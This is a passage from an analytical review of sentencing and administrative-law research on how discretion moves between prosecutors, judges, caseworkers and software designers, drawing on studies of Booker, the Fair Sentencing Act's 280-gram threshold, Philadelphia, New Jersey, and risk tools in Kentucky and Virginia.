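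The Sentencing Commission then reported that racial disparity had grown sharply. It found that Black men received sentences 5.5% longer than similar white men between May 2003 and Booker, 15.2% longer in the nearly three years after Booker, and 19.5% longer after further Supreme Court decisions in December 2007 confirmed judges' freedom. The Commission asked Congress to tighten the rules again. But its starting figure came from an unusual period, just after Congress had passed a law to discourage judges from going below the guidelines. According to the staff essay, the Commission's own estimate for the preceding period, when the guidelines were also binding, was 11.2%.

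Starr and Rehavi objected that the Commission had measured each sentence against the recommended one. In the post office example, this leaves out whatever the prosecutor contributed. The problem is bigger in a comparison over time, because the amount left out can change. Starr and Rehavi used about 120,000 cases from May 2003 to September 2009 to estimate the gap between Black and white men's sentences in three ways, all of which allow for criminal record, age, education and district.

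| What the comparison also holds constant | Gap at the start (months) | Gap at the end (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest offence | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Recommended sentence | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Recommended sentence, and whether the judge departed from the range | 0.9 | 4.2 |

The last row, which is closest to the Commission's method, shows disparity rising, while the first shows a small fall that could be chance. The results differ because the *recommended* sentences of Black and white men arrested for similar crimes were moving closer together. The difference between them shrank by nearly one offence level, or about five months in an average case. Researchers who held the recommended sentence constant excluded this improvement and measured only the part of the gap that judges added, which was growing.

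Starr and Rehavi found no evidence that overall disparity increased, and the table supports them. The table also supports something closer to the hydraulic thesis. They say that the source of disparity may have shifted, with the earlier stages becoming slightly less important and the judge's decision slightly more. We would expect this pattern if some power had returned to judges after Booker while the total gap barely changed. Even at the end of the period, though, the gap measured from arrest was much larger than the part that judges added. The shift was also gradual, and Starr and Rehavi do not attribute it to Booker.

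### Looking for a sudden break

To isolate *Booker*'s effect, Starr and Rehavi looked for a jump in January 2005 that existing trends could not explain. Lawyers had some warning, because the Supreme Court had struck down a similar state system six months earlier in *Blakely v. Washington*. Starr and Rehavi therefore used only the five federal circuits whose appeals courts had ruled that the federal guidelines still applied after *Blakely*.

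Starr and Rehavi examined charging, plea bargaining and sentencing separately by looking in turn at cases charged, settled or sentenced just after Booker. In cases charged just after the decision, mandatory minimums became more common for Black defendants. The difference between Black and white defendants grew by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on how the trend was fitted. We would expect this if prosecutors turned to mandatory minimums as the one tool that still bound judges. But most of the jump came in the first three months, especially the first, and charging then roughly returned to its earlier path. The difference had also been unusually small just before Booker, which makes the jump look bigger. Starr and Rehavi suggest that prosecutors may have panicked and then relaxed when sentences did not fall sharply, but they call this speculation.

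They found no clear break in plea bargaining. In cases *sentenced* just after Booker, the racial gap in sentences seemed to shrink by 4 to 15 months, though only two of the four estimates were statistically significant. These results weigh against the fear that judges would use their freedom to treat Black defendants worse. But the results cover only the immediate aftermath, and judges may have changed their habits more slowly.

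Another result, unrelated to race, also bears on displacement. Sentences did not get shorter in the long run after Booker, even though judges went below the guidelines much more often. Starr and Rehavi roughly calculate that about 8% of defendants received a departure they would not have received before. The average departure was 29 months, so the average sentence should have fallen by about 2.3 months. Over the same years, however, offence levels gradually rose by about half a level, which added about two months. If prosecutors were pressing for harsher findings of fact to offset the departures, this would be displacement, and the departure figures would not show it. But because the rise was gradual, the method can't link it to Booker.

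### The Commission's staff reply

The staff who had produced the Commission's figures defended them in *Why Judges Matter at Sentencing*. They argued that judges must by law begin with the guideline range, so a study that ignores it misdescribes how sentencing works. They also thought the recommended sentence was a better guide to the crime than the arrest record, because by sentencing the judge has heard evidence from both sides. Arrest codes do not show the size of the loss in a fraud or distinguish a gang's leader from a junior member.

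Starr and Rehavi had gathered evidence that answers several of these points. White defendants tended to have caused larger financial losses, so the missing information probably makes the racial gap look smaller than it is. Adjustments for a defendant's role in a group differed by only 0.04 of an offence level between Black and white defendants. Adding details about guns, drugs and conspiracies from officers' written notes, which were available for about half the 2014 sample, barely changed the estimate. The staff also said that prosecutors often help decide whom to arrest and for what, but the gap was the same when Rehavi and Starr excluded cases in which an indictment came before the arrest.

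Two of the staff's other objections are stronger. Starr and Rehavi could match only 68% of cases across the four agencies' records, and the unmatched cases may differ from the others. Their study of first charges also left out drug and immigration cases, the two largest groups in the federal courts. Their analysis of Booker included drug cases, so the second objection applies much less to their findings on disparity over time.

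The two sides also argued over whether to hold constant the judge's decision to depart from the range. The staff pointed out that the Commission's racial gap would have been larger without this control, because white men were more likely to get a departure from the court. The table confirms this, but the gap grows by 3.3 months with or without the control, so resolving this dispute would not tell us whether disparity increased. The answer depends on whether researchers start from the arrest or from the recommended sentence. The Commission's measure is reasonable for testing whether judges follow the guidelines evenly. To find out whether discretion has moved, we need to start from the arrest, because the recommended sentence already includes the effects of the prosecutor's choices.

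Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach (2012) studied several changes in judges' discretion and got mixed results. Starr and Rehavi summarise the article as concluding that wider discretion did not increase racial disparity and may have reduced it. Cody Tuttle, an economist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes it differently. He says that both this article and one by Crystal Yang (2015) found that sentences rose unequally by race after judges gained discretion, with the increase concentrated at mandatory minimums. Both descriptions could be right if judges used their own discretion fairly evenly while the minimums, which depend on prosecutors' charges, increased disparity.

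### A threshold that moved from 50 grams to 280

Tuttle found some of the clearest evidence of officials working around a rule. Federal law sets a ten-year mandatory minimum for trafficking at least a set amount of a drug. In August 2010, the Fair Sentencing Act raised that amount for crack cocaine from 50 grams to 280. Congress wanted to narrow the gap between the penalties for crack and powder cocaine, which had mainly hurt Black defendants. A dealer with 100 grams of crack no longer faced an automatic ten years, unless the prosecutor could attribute another 180 grams to him.

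Prosecutors can raise the amount that counts toward the threshold above what the police seized by using informants' testimony about earlier sales, or by attributing the drugs sold by a whole conspiracy to each member. If officials are steering cases over the threshold, cases should pile up just above it, a pattern called bunching. The new threshold of 280 grams was well suited to detecting this. Cases often cluster at round numbers like 50 or 100 grams for innocent reasons, but hardly anyone had a reason to record 280 grams before Congress chose that figure.

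Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, compared the amounts recorded in 50,273 federal crack sentences before and after the change.

| Amount of crack recorded at sentencing | Share of cases before | Share of cases after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 g | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 to 28 g | 29.7% | 22.2% |
| 28 to 50 g | 11.0% | 14.5% |
| 50 to 280 g | 38.6% | 35.9% |
| 280 to 290 g | 0.5% | 3.8% |
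| 290 to 1,000 g | 9.0% | 10.3% |

The share of cases between 280 and 290 grams rose by 3.3 percentage points, to nearly eight times its earlier level. The share between 50 and 280 grams fell by 2.7 points, enough to account for about 80% of the increase, though the margin of error is wide. The share above 290 grams did not fall, which is evidence against a more innocent explanation, that prosecutors had dealers with much larger amounts and agreed to record only 280 grams as part of a deal. Bunching was also about twice as strong among defendants who went to trial and made no deal, whereas it should have been weaker among them if deals were the cause.

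The table can't show who caused the bunching at 280 grams. Dealers might have started carrying different amounts, or the police might have changed what they looked for. Tuttle found no bunching at 280 grams in records of drug seizures. It first appeared in the prosecutors' case files. Among prosecutors with at least ten drug cases after 2010, about 30% had an unusual share of cases just above the threshold. With so few cases each, one or two could put a prosecutor in that group by chance. Statistical methods that allow for this gave estimates between 22% and 30%, so a minority of prosecutors accounted for the bunching.

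Those prosecutors seemed to do this habitually. The ones with many cases just above the old 50-gram threshold were more likely to have cases just above the new one. They tended to keep bringing such cases when they moved to another district, and after they arrived, other prosecutors there began bringing them more often. Judges with many 280-gram cases did not show a similar pattern at the other thresholds.

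The bunching affected Black and Hispanic defendants more. Their share of cases at 280 to 290 grams rose by 3.4 percentage points, against about 1.3 for white defendants. Before 2010, when 280 grams was not yet a sentencing threshold, the amounts recorded between 60 and 280 grams were almost identical across the groups, so differences in how much people sold probably don't explain the gap. Only 544 of the defendants sentenced after the change were white, but Tuttle found that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. The gap was wider in states where people searched Google more often for a racial slur. That correlation suggests prejudice but can't show any particular prosecutor's motives.

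None of this proves that anyone made up drug quantities. Before 2010, a prosecutor with a 100-gram case had little reason to look for evidence of earlier sales, but afterwards had a strong one. A Supreme Court decision gives some indication of how good the additional evidence was. Until June 2013, the judge decided the quantity and had only to find it more likely than not. In *Alleyne v. United States*, the Court ruled that a jury must find any fact that triggers a mandatory minimum beyond a reasonable doubt. Most defendants still pleaded guilty, but they could now threaten to make the prosecutor prove all 280 grams to a jury.

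In the prosecutors' files, the share of cases at 280 to 290 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016. (These shares are higher than those in the sentencing data, probably because the files often omit the quantity.) This fall of about a quarter is consistent with some of the cases having rested on evidence that would not have persuaded a jury, but most of the bunching remained.

Alleyne's share of the fall is less certain. Tuttle estimated the sudden change around the date of the ruling, compared with the same date in other years. He found a statistically significant drop of 17 percentage points using cases from 150 days on either side. With 120 days or fewer, the estimated drop was 13 or 14 points and not significant. These estimates are all larger than the 9.1% average for the earlier period, so they must partly reflect a surge just before the ruling. Two months after Alleyne,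 Attorney General Eric Holder also told prosecutors not to charge non-violent defendants who had short records with quantities that would trigger a minimum sentence. Tuttle doubts that this explains the fall, because over two-thirds of the defendants at 280 to 290 grams had records too long to qualify. Bunching also did not change when Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew Holder's instruction in May 2017.

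The extra grams lengthened defendants' sentences. After 2010, sentences averaged 9.6 years for defendants with 270 to 280 grams and 11.4 years for those with 280 to 290 grams. But the reform achieved most of what Congress intended. Crack sentences fell by about 1.3 years on average compared with sentences for other drugs.

By a rough estimate from these figures, prosecutors undid only a small part of the reform. About 3.3% of defendants moved to the new 280-gram threshold. If each received about two more years, that added less than a month to the average crack sentence. If they came from across the 50-to-280-gram range, where the average sentence was 7.9 years, each received about three and a half more years, which added a little under a month and a half to the average. Both amounts are small compared with the fall of more than fifteen months. The estimate leaves out any steering at the lower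 threshold of 28 grams, which now triggers a five-year minimum. It also averages over all defendants, so it doesn't show differences by race. Among defendants with more than 50 grams, who had the most to gain from the reform, sentences fell for all groups but fell more for white defendants, so the racial gap widened.

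## What decides whether discretion moves, and where it goes?

A rule that restricts one official often gives another an opportunity to use discretion, but officials don't always take it. After 2010, every federal prosecutor with a crack case faced the same new threshold of 280 grams, but only a minority seem to have steered cases over it. Prosecutors in Minnesota reduced fewer charges statewide than before when the state's guidelines gave them a similar opportunity in 1980.

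### Four conditions

Discretion moves only if somebody still wants an outcome that the rule blocks. Miethe suggested that prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers in Minnesota shared a sense of what punishment each crime deserved. If the new sentencing guidelines roughly matched that shared sense, few lawyers or judges had a reason to work around them.

Discretion can move only if someone who wants the old outcome can produce it through another decision. A prosecutor can replace a judge's leniency by reducing the charge, provided the criminal code contains a lesser offence that fits. But if a police department forbids officers to shoot at moving cars, no later decision by a prosecutor or judge can substitute for the shot. An officer could still shoot and then report that the driver had steered at him, so a researcher testing such a rule would need to read the reports as well as count the shots.

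The lever must also be cheap to use, and the person using it must be unlikely to get caught or overruled. A rough inequality combines all this. People use a lever when

benefit > effort + (chance of getting caught × penalty)

In the housing office from the first section, the council has banned overrides, and a caseworker thinks the tenant whose landlord threatened to change the locks should get a grant. Suppose the caseworker would give up two hours of free time to get the tenant one. He could falsify the file in 12 minutes by recording the threat as a formal notice to leave. If auditors found the false entry, he would face a reprimand, which he would give up 40 hours to avoid. He could also help the tenant write an appeal, or write a memo asking the manager to lower the threshold. Assume all three would work.

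| Lever | Effort | Total cost if auditors check 1 file in 50 | Total cost if auditors check 1 file in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entry | 0.2 hours | 1.0 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Help with an appeal | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Memo to the manager | 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |

When auditors check one file in 50, the false entry is the least burdensome option. The caseworker would give up two hours to help the tenant, and the false entry burdens him less than that, so he makes it. When they check one in 10, he helps with the appeal instead. The tenant's case still depends on judgement, but an appeal panel now exercises it openly. If the council then abolishes appeals, every remaining option burdens the caseworker more than losing two hours would, and the tenant goes without. A colleague willing to give up five hours would still write the memo. The same rule can therefore remove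 one person's discretion but only move another's.

People don't do these sums at work, and we can't observe how much a caseworker or prosecutor values an outcome. This makes the inequality too flexible, because we can explain any result afterwards by supposing that the benefit was large or small. The inequality is more useful when one of its terms changes and we can check what people do next. For instance, *Alleyne* made 280 grams harder to prove, and bunching at that weight fell afterwards.

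### When the benefit falls

The First Step Act of 2018 instead lowered the benefit to prosecutors of pushing a defendant's drug quantity over the ten-year threshold. It reduced the extra punishment for some federal defendants with earlier drug convictions and let more people avoid mandatory minimums altogether, so crossing the threshold added less prison time on average.

The effort prosecutors needed to reach a drug-quantity threshold varied by region. They often reached one by charging a conspiracy, and federal appeals courts disagreed about how much of a conspiracy's drugs to count against each member. In four of the twelve regional circuits, prosecutors had to prove only the group's total. In five others, they had to prove the amount that each member was responsible for or could reasonably have foreseen, which usually took more evidence. The other three circuits had not ruled on the question.

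*The Power of Minimum Sentencing* (Cooper, 2022) used this difference and data on five drugs to test a model much like the inequality above. Conspiracy charges appeared in over 83% of the cases exactly at the threshold, but in fewer than half of those somewhat above or below it. After the Act, far fewer cases landed exactly on the threshold. But the gap between minority and white defendants narrowed only in the circuits where steering took more effort. In the circuits where steering was easy, bunching at the threshold fell for white defendants but not for Black and Hispanic defendants.

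Cooper concludes that prosecutors either saw more benefit in steering minority defendants over the threshold or found it less burdensome. The method can't separate the two, so it can't distinguish prejudice from a difference in the available evidence. The result also depends on counting the three undecided circuits as ones where steering is hard. Still, it suggests that people may steer outcomes even for a smaller benefit when doing so takes almost no effort.

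Cooper's model also implies that a milder law can sometimes *increase* steering. Suppose a prosecutor thinks a dealer deserves 12 years, and the choice is between 7 years below the threshold and 20 above it. Seven is closer, so the prosecutor leaves the quantity alone. If legislators cut the upper sentence to 15 years, 15 is closer, and the prosecutor has a reason to look for more grams. People work around a rule to get the outcome they think is right, which is not always the harshest or most lenient one available.

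### Leverage without evasion

Prosecutors can also gain influence without working around any rules, as in the earlier burglary example. Reinganum's *Sentencing guidelines, judicial discretion and plea bargaining* uses game theory to model another way that rules for judges affect plea bargains.

In the model, everyone agrees on the right sentence for each version of a crime, but only the defendant knows how bad his own version was. He offers to plead guilty in return for a certain sentence, and the prosecutor accepts or goes to trial. The trial may reveal the truth, in which case the judge imposes the right sentence. If it doesn't, the judge imposes a default sentence, which is either the judge's own best guess or a figure that a sentencing commission fixed in advance. The prosecutor wants long sentences but also wants to avoid the cost of trials. The defendant's offer works out as

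offer = (1 − *u*) × *s* + *u* × *d* − *k*

Here *s* is the sentence the defendant deserves, *u* is the chance that a trial fails to reveal it, *d* is the default, and *k* is the prosecutor's cost of going to trial, expressed in months of prison. Suppose the defendant deserves 40 months, one trial in four is uninformative, and the prosecutor's cost is equivalent to 3 months. With a default of 36 months, the defendant offers 30 + 9 − 3 = 36 months. If the commission raises the default to 48 months, he offers 39, so the prosecutor gets three more months without doing anything differently.

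The commission has a reason to set a higher default than judges would. If prosecutors accepted low offers as readily as high ones, everyone would claim to have committed the mildest version of the crime. So prosecutors reject low offers more often, and the people who go to trial tend to be those who did the least. Judges who have to guess therefore choose a fairly low default, which is right for the defendants they see. The commission also considers the more serious offenders who plead guilty, and it can influence them only by changing what they expect at trial. Judges and commissioners can therefore disagree about the default even when they agree on what every crime deserves.

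The chance that a defendant goes to trial is

1 − *e*^(−(1 − *u*)(*m* − *s*)/*K*)

where *m* is the right sentence for the worst version of the crime and *K* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial. The default, *d*, does not appear, so in this model stricter guidelines lengthen sentences without changing how many people plead guilty. That matches what the US Sentencing Commission reported in 1991. It attributed an increase of about eight months in the average federal sentence to the guidelines and the 1989 Supreme Court decision that upheld them, but found no effect on the plea rate, which had stayed between 85% and 88% of resolved cases.

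The match holds for only a few years, because guilty pleas later rose to 97% of federal convictions. The formula also produces realistic trial rates only under odd assumptions. If the worst version of the crime in the example deserves 60 months, the defendant's chance of a trial falls to 12% only when the two sides' combined trial costs are equivalent to almost ten years in prison, or when most trials fail to establish the facts. The model is therefore better evidence that guidelines can strengthen prosecutors in this way than that they actually did.

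The shift can even reverse direction. When the prosecutor makes the offer in Reinganum's model, the bargains may be too harsh, especially if a trial would cost the defendant much more than the prosecutor. The commission may then want a *lower* default than judges would choose, and a constraint on judges would weaken prosecutors, as Alschuler thought shorter fixed sentences might.

In both versions, the commission regulates judges to influence prosecutors, whom it can't easily observe. Richman's *Institutional Coordination and Sentencing Reform* similarly proposes studying sentencing rules as a way to control the prosecutors who handle individual cases. A chief prosecutor can also restrict them directly.

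### Philadelphia restricts its own prosecutors

In November 2017, Philadelphia voters elected Lawrence Krasner as district attorney on a promise of reform. In February 2018, his office told prosecutors to offer shorter sentences for less serious crimes and to ask for less probation, but set no overall target. In March 2019, it set a target for felony sentences to average no more than 18 months of supervision (time in custody plus any parole or probation) across the office, with a maximum of three years. The new targets also applied to the sentences prosecutors requested from the judge after a defendant had refused their offer. Under both policies, prosecutors needed a supervisor's written approval for any exception.

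Nguyen and Ouss (2026), in *Prosecutorial Guidelines and Courtroom Workgroups*, compared changes in 5,966 Philadelphia cases with changes in about 39,000 cases from the rest of Pennsylvania. They excluded drug cases and misdemeanours, which other reforms had affected at the same time, and in Philadelphia they included only cases handled by prosecutors with at least two years' experience. The table shows each policy's estimated effect in Philadelphia.

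| | 2018 policy | 2019 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Total supervision | −7.1 months (13%) | −12.7 months (23%) |
| Time in custody | −4.0 months | −8.4 months |
| Share of cases ending in a prison sentence | −4 points | −6 points |
| Share ending in a negotiated plea | +6 points | no detectable change |
| Share ending in an open plea or a trial verdict | −5 points | no detectable change |

In a negotiated plea, the defendant accepts the prosecutor's proposed sentence, while in an open plea he admits guilt and leaves the sentence to the judge. Nguyen and Ouss conclude that clearer terms encouraged defendants to choose open pleas. But negotiated pleas were about as common under Philadelphia's 2019 policy as they had been before 2018, after accounting for a slight decline in other counties and changes in Philadelphia's mix of cases. Without those adjustments, negotiated pleas fell from 41% of the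 city's cases before the policies to 34% under the 2019 policy.

The rise and fall in negotiated pleas is the better evidence that defendants responded. The first policy made plea offers more attractive, and more defendants accepted them. Defendants who refused still risked a prosecutor asking the judge for a much longer sentence. The second policy capped that request too, which made refusing less risky, and the increase in negotiated pleas disappeared even though the sentences offered were now even shorter.

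Defendants also seem to have changed how they reached a judge. Under the 2019 policy, open pleas in the early phase of a case rose by 4 percentage points from only 5% of outcomes, while trial verdicts fell by 3 points from 15%. These figures are less certain because they have no comparison with other counties. If they are right, open pleas moved some discretion from prosecutors to judges, but the decline in trials roughly offset this shift, since judges also choose the sentence after a trial.

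The policy still achieved its aim. Nguyen and Ouss found no sign that prosecutors who disliked the short sentences held out for convictions on more serious charges. Those convictions bring much longer sentences. Defendants at levels 11 and 12 of Pennsylvania's 15-point scale of seriousness received 99 months on average, against 55 months at levels 9 and 10. Some judges, who did not have to follow the prosecutors' recommendations, may have imposed longer sentences to compensate, but average sentences fell by almost a quarter. The reductions were similar for Black and white defendants.

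Several of the conditions for displacement were weak in Philadelphia. A prosecutor who wanted to exceed the targets had to persuade a supervisor in writing, and defence lawyers could compare any offer with the published policy. Defendants gained some room to choose, but they wanted shorter sentences, as Krasner did, and discretion need not defeat a rule when it moves to people who share the rule's aim. The result might differ if a chief prosecutor tried to lengthen sentences, since defence lawyers would then have strong reason to look for ways around the policy. It may also differ in offices whose leaders care less about enforcing their own rules.

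### New Jersey's rules follow the prosecutors

When discretion moves, it can become more or less accountable. A decision is accountable to the extent that other people can see it, learn the reasons for it and get it changed. In Detroit, the choice to spare a robber the mandatory minimum moved from a judge in open court to a prosecutor who normally gave no reasons. In Philadelphia, a defendant who chose an open plea moved the sentencing decision from the prosecutor to a judge. Officials can also make discretion more accountable without moving it back, as New Jersey tried to do.

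New Jersey's 1987 drug law required at least three years in prison without parole for dealing most drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. Prosecutors could waive that minimum in a plea deal, and judges could not go below the sentence in the deal. In 1992 the state's Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could keep this power only if they followed written guidelines, stated their reasons on the record and accepted review by a judge. The attorney general then wrote guidelines, but they required each of the 21 county prosecutors to adopt their own plea policy.

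In *State v. Brimage*, Justice Garibaldi (1998) described the case of a 20-year-old who lived near a high school in Somerset County and was caught with about six grams of cocaine. A public defender estimated what plea deal prosecutors elsewhere would have offered him in 1996.

| County | Likely offer |
|---|---|
| Gloucester, Hudson, Ocean, Bergen | Probation with 364 days in the county jail |
| Mercer, Salem | One year without parole, if he pleaded before indictment |
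| Sussex | Three years, one of them without parole |
| Camden | Three years, with no minimum before parole |
| Somerset (his actual offer) | Four years, three of them without parole |

The lightest offer could mean as little as 90 days in jail. Prosecutors in Ocean, Bergen, Sussex and Somerset had all said they were using the attorney general's guidelines unchanged. The Somerset prosecutor refused to waive the minimum, in part, the prosecutor said, because the office, unlike some others, had enough staff to take the case to trial.

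After the court had dealt with the choices of individual prosecutors, the differences reappeared between county policies. Garibaldi called this "the formalization of disparity" and ordered the attorney general to write one set of guidelines for the whole state within 90 days. Counties could still take their backlogs into account, but only as the statewide guidelines specified.

The revised version, the New Jersey Attorney General's *Brimage Guidelines 2* (2004), looks much like sentencing guidelines for judges. A grid gives the normal plea offer for each combination of offence and criminal record, and a prosecutor may move up or down from it only if a points system allows. The guidelines also address the obvious ways around these limits. They restrict charge bargaining by requiring prosecutors to charge the most serious covered offence they can prove and barring them from substituting an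 offence outside the guidelines, such as conspiracy. They restrict fact bargaining by barring prosecutors from ignoring relevant facts, such as a weapon. Prosecutors must also give the court and the defence a completed worksheet showing how they arrived at the offer.

Prosecutors still judge which offences they can prove, how much to take off for weak evidence and how much a defendant's cooperation is worth. Discretion could plausibly have moved to these judgments, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did. In *Prosecutorial Guidelines*, Pfaff says he found no formal study of the guidelines' effect on plea deals, only informal accounts that deals became more consistent. He notes that New Jersey is one of four states that appoint their county prosecutors. Elected prosecutors in other states might ignore a similar order from an attorney general unless the courts enforced it.

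The guidelines still apply, though a 2010 law removed some school-zone cases from them. In *Two Proposals For Reforming New Jersey’s Brimage System of Plea Bargaining*, Thompson (2024) argues that the court's review is weaker than it looks. In 1999, an appeals court refused to correct an alleged miscalculation partly because the defendant had not objected at the original hearing. Since then, a judge may check the prosecutor's arithmetic without an objection but doesn't have to. A defendant who objects must show by clear and convincing evidence that the decision was arbitrary. His lawyer, often a public defender with a heavy caseload, has to know the guidelines and the facts well enough to spot the error. Thompson proposes a short hearing on the worksheet in every case, so that review no longer depends on the defence noticing a mistake.

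## When officials are given algorithms to follow, where does their judgement go?

New Jersey's prosecutors work through their grid and points system on a worksheet. Many public agencies have put rules of this kind into software, and some add a risk score, a number calculated from past cases that ranks people by, for example, how likely they are to reoffend. The official handling the case then has fewer choices to make. The choices taken from that official can move up to the people who design the software, as when the invented housing office's contractor settled what "serious risk" meant, or down to the staff who enter the facts. Officials can also keep a choice by quietly ignoring the software.

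### From grants officers to programmers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials at the Dutch State Student Grants Department once had great freedom to decide who got a grant and how much. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

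Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so officials gradually lost discretion. By the early 1980s they mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a detailed new statute in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the software produced the decision. An official looked at a case only if the student objected.

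Dutch speeding fines changed in a similar way. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge decided the case if the driver still refused to pay. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends out a fixed fine. The new law took away prosecutors' power to reduce the fine if a driver proved that a road sign had been missing, and gave that power to no one else.

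Other choices did move, because somebody had to turn the statutes into code. Bovens and Zouridis argue that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts took over the role of front-line officials, since they decide what vague terms mean and which systems share data. For example, an administrative court rejected the way designers had interpreted the rules on students' travel expenses when they turned them into an algorithm. The designers' interpretation applied to every student, whereas a grants officer who misread the rules would have affected only the students whose files that officer handled.

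The two histories show convincingly that front-line officials lost discretion. They are weaker evidence of how much designers gained, which Bovens and Zouridis did not measure. The account also covers only large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed rules, which excludes work such as teaching or nursing.

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, kept the main claim but added that where the law is complex, staff can still steer a case by choosing what information to enter. They also report that Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) found front-line staff in automated agencies still interpreting rules and making choices, and concluded that software had concealed discretion rather than shifted it. Higher up, Zouridis and colleagues added data analysts to the people with power, because analysts work out which kinds of case count as risky.

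By 2020, software was also deciding about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that Dutch citizens filed each year. The resulting income figure goes into a national database, which other agencies use to decide who qualifies for means-tested benefits. How a tax programmer interprets "income" can therefore determine whether another agency grants someone a benefit.

### Foot-dragging in a police department and a court

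Front-line staff don't always accept the loss of their discretion. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) combines two ethnographic studies, based on time spent observing people at work. One took place in a large urban police department that used software to predict where crimes would happen and who might be involved. The other took place in a midsized criminal court where staff had several tools for scoring defendants' risk.

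Among both police and legal professionals, supporters of the algorithms described them as more objective than human judgement. Many intended users feared that their experience would count for less and that managers would watch them more closely. Brayne and Christin found that people resisted mainly through foot-dragging, which meant using the technology as little and as slowly as possible, and data obfuscation, which meant making the data it collects or relies on less clear. Police officers were under more direct pressure to use the algorithms, while the legal professionals could ignore them without consequences. Brayne and Christin attribute this difference to the stricter hierarchy and closer supervision in the police.

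They conclude that predictive technologies "displace discretion to less visible" parts of an organisation, where it is also less accountable. This is close to the hydraulic thesis, but the two forms of resistance support it to different degrees. A lawyer who ignores a risk score still makes the decision that lawyers made before the tool was introduced, so the discretion hasn't moved, though managers may wrongly believe that lawyers now follow the score. Jorna and Wagenaar called this concealment. Data obfuscation is closer to real displacement, because people who can no longer choose the outcome openly can influence it through the data.

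Fieldwork is well suited to finding tactics like foot-dragging, which official databases don't record, and observers can also ask people why they use them. But fieldwork in one police department and one court can't show how common these tactics are elsewhere, or how many arrests or sentences they changed. The two organisations also differ in more than their hierarchies, so it is plausible but untested that hierarchy explains why court staff had more freedom.

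### Kentucky's judges get a recommendation

Economists have measured the effect of giving judges a recommendation they may override. In Kentucky, a court employee scored each arrested person from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly about criminal record, then phoned a judge and reported whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14 points, which covered the low and moderate levels. The scoring did not change. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

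Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. Judges could already learn the risk level before the law, so a change in their decisions would suggest that the recommendation itself had an effect. After the law, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, while the share for high-risk defendants hardly moved.

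To estimate the effect on marginal cases, Albright compared defendants who scored just below 14 points with those who scored just above. After the law, being just below the threshold raised the chance of lenient bail by 13.7 percentage points. The recommendation can't account for all of this, because the label also changed from "moderate" to "high" at 14 points, and defendants above that line were more likely to have a felony record. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.1 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 7.6 percentage points for the recommendation itself, an increase of almost 50% relative to the 16% of defendants at 14 points who got lenient bail.

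The 6.1-point figure is imprecise because it comes from only three months of data. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may not have done before. When Albright accounted for this, the estimated effect of the recommendation fell only slightly, to 6.2 points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges' reputations. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the public may blame the judge. After the law took effect, the judge could reply that legislators had recommended the release. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because some judges may instead have taken the law as a sign of what the state now expected.

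The judges kept almost all of their formal discretion, and they used it. Even after the increase, more than half of the defendants with a lenient recommendation had to post money or stay in jail. Yet legislators gained a lot of influence by choosing the threshold. According to Albright, a threshold of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. Legislators chose 14, which meant recommending leniency for 90% of defendants when judges had been granting it to about a third.

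Because judges still had discretion, the new policy had uneven effects. White defendants benefited more from it than Black defendants with the same risk score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. As with New Jersey's first plea guidelines, the results of a statewide policy depended on who applied it and where.

### Virginia's judges overrule the score

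Virginia gave its judges a similar tool for sentencing. The state had lengthened sentences for violent offenders in the 1990s and wanted to free prison beds by keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. From July 2002, its sentencing commission recommended "diversion", meaning probation or another lighter punishment, for drug, theft and fraud offenders with low risk scores, but judges could ignore the advice.

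Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed only 44% of the recommendations to divert defendants from jail or prison, but the tool still affected sentencing. Defendants who just missed the recommendation were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those who just qualified, and their sentences were about 23% longer. But the overall share of nonviolent offenders in jail or prison stayed the same, apparently because judges became harsher towards people without the recommendation, which cancelled out the leniency towards people with it. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

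Age was the clearest reason for overriding the score. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's risk score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only 9. This makes sense as prediction, because young people reoffend more. But courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. Virginia's judges continued to do so, and were 6 or 7 percentage points more likely to give diversion to defendants under 23 than to older ones with the same score and recommended sentence.

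After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, it rose by 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add in the published version of the article that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young defendants' sentences. By overriding the tool, judges therefore prevented much of what the state wanted, but they also preserved a principle that the score left out.

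Other overrides are harder to defend. Judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to grant diversion to high-scoring Black defendants than to comparable white defendants. Racial disparities didn't detectably change statewide, but they grew in the courts where judges seemed to respond most to the tool.

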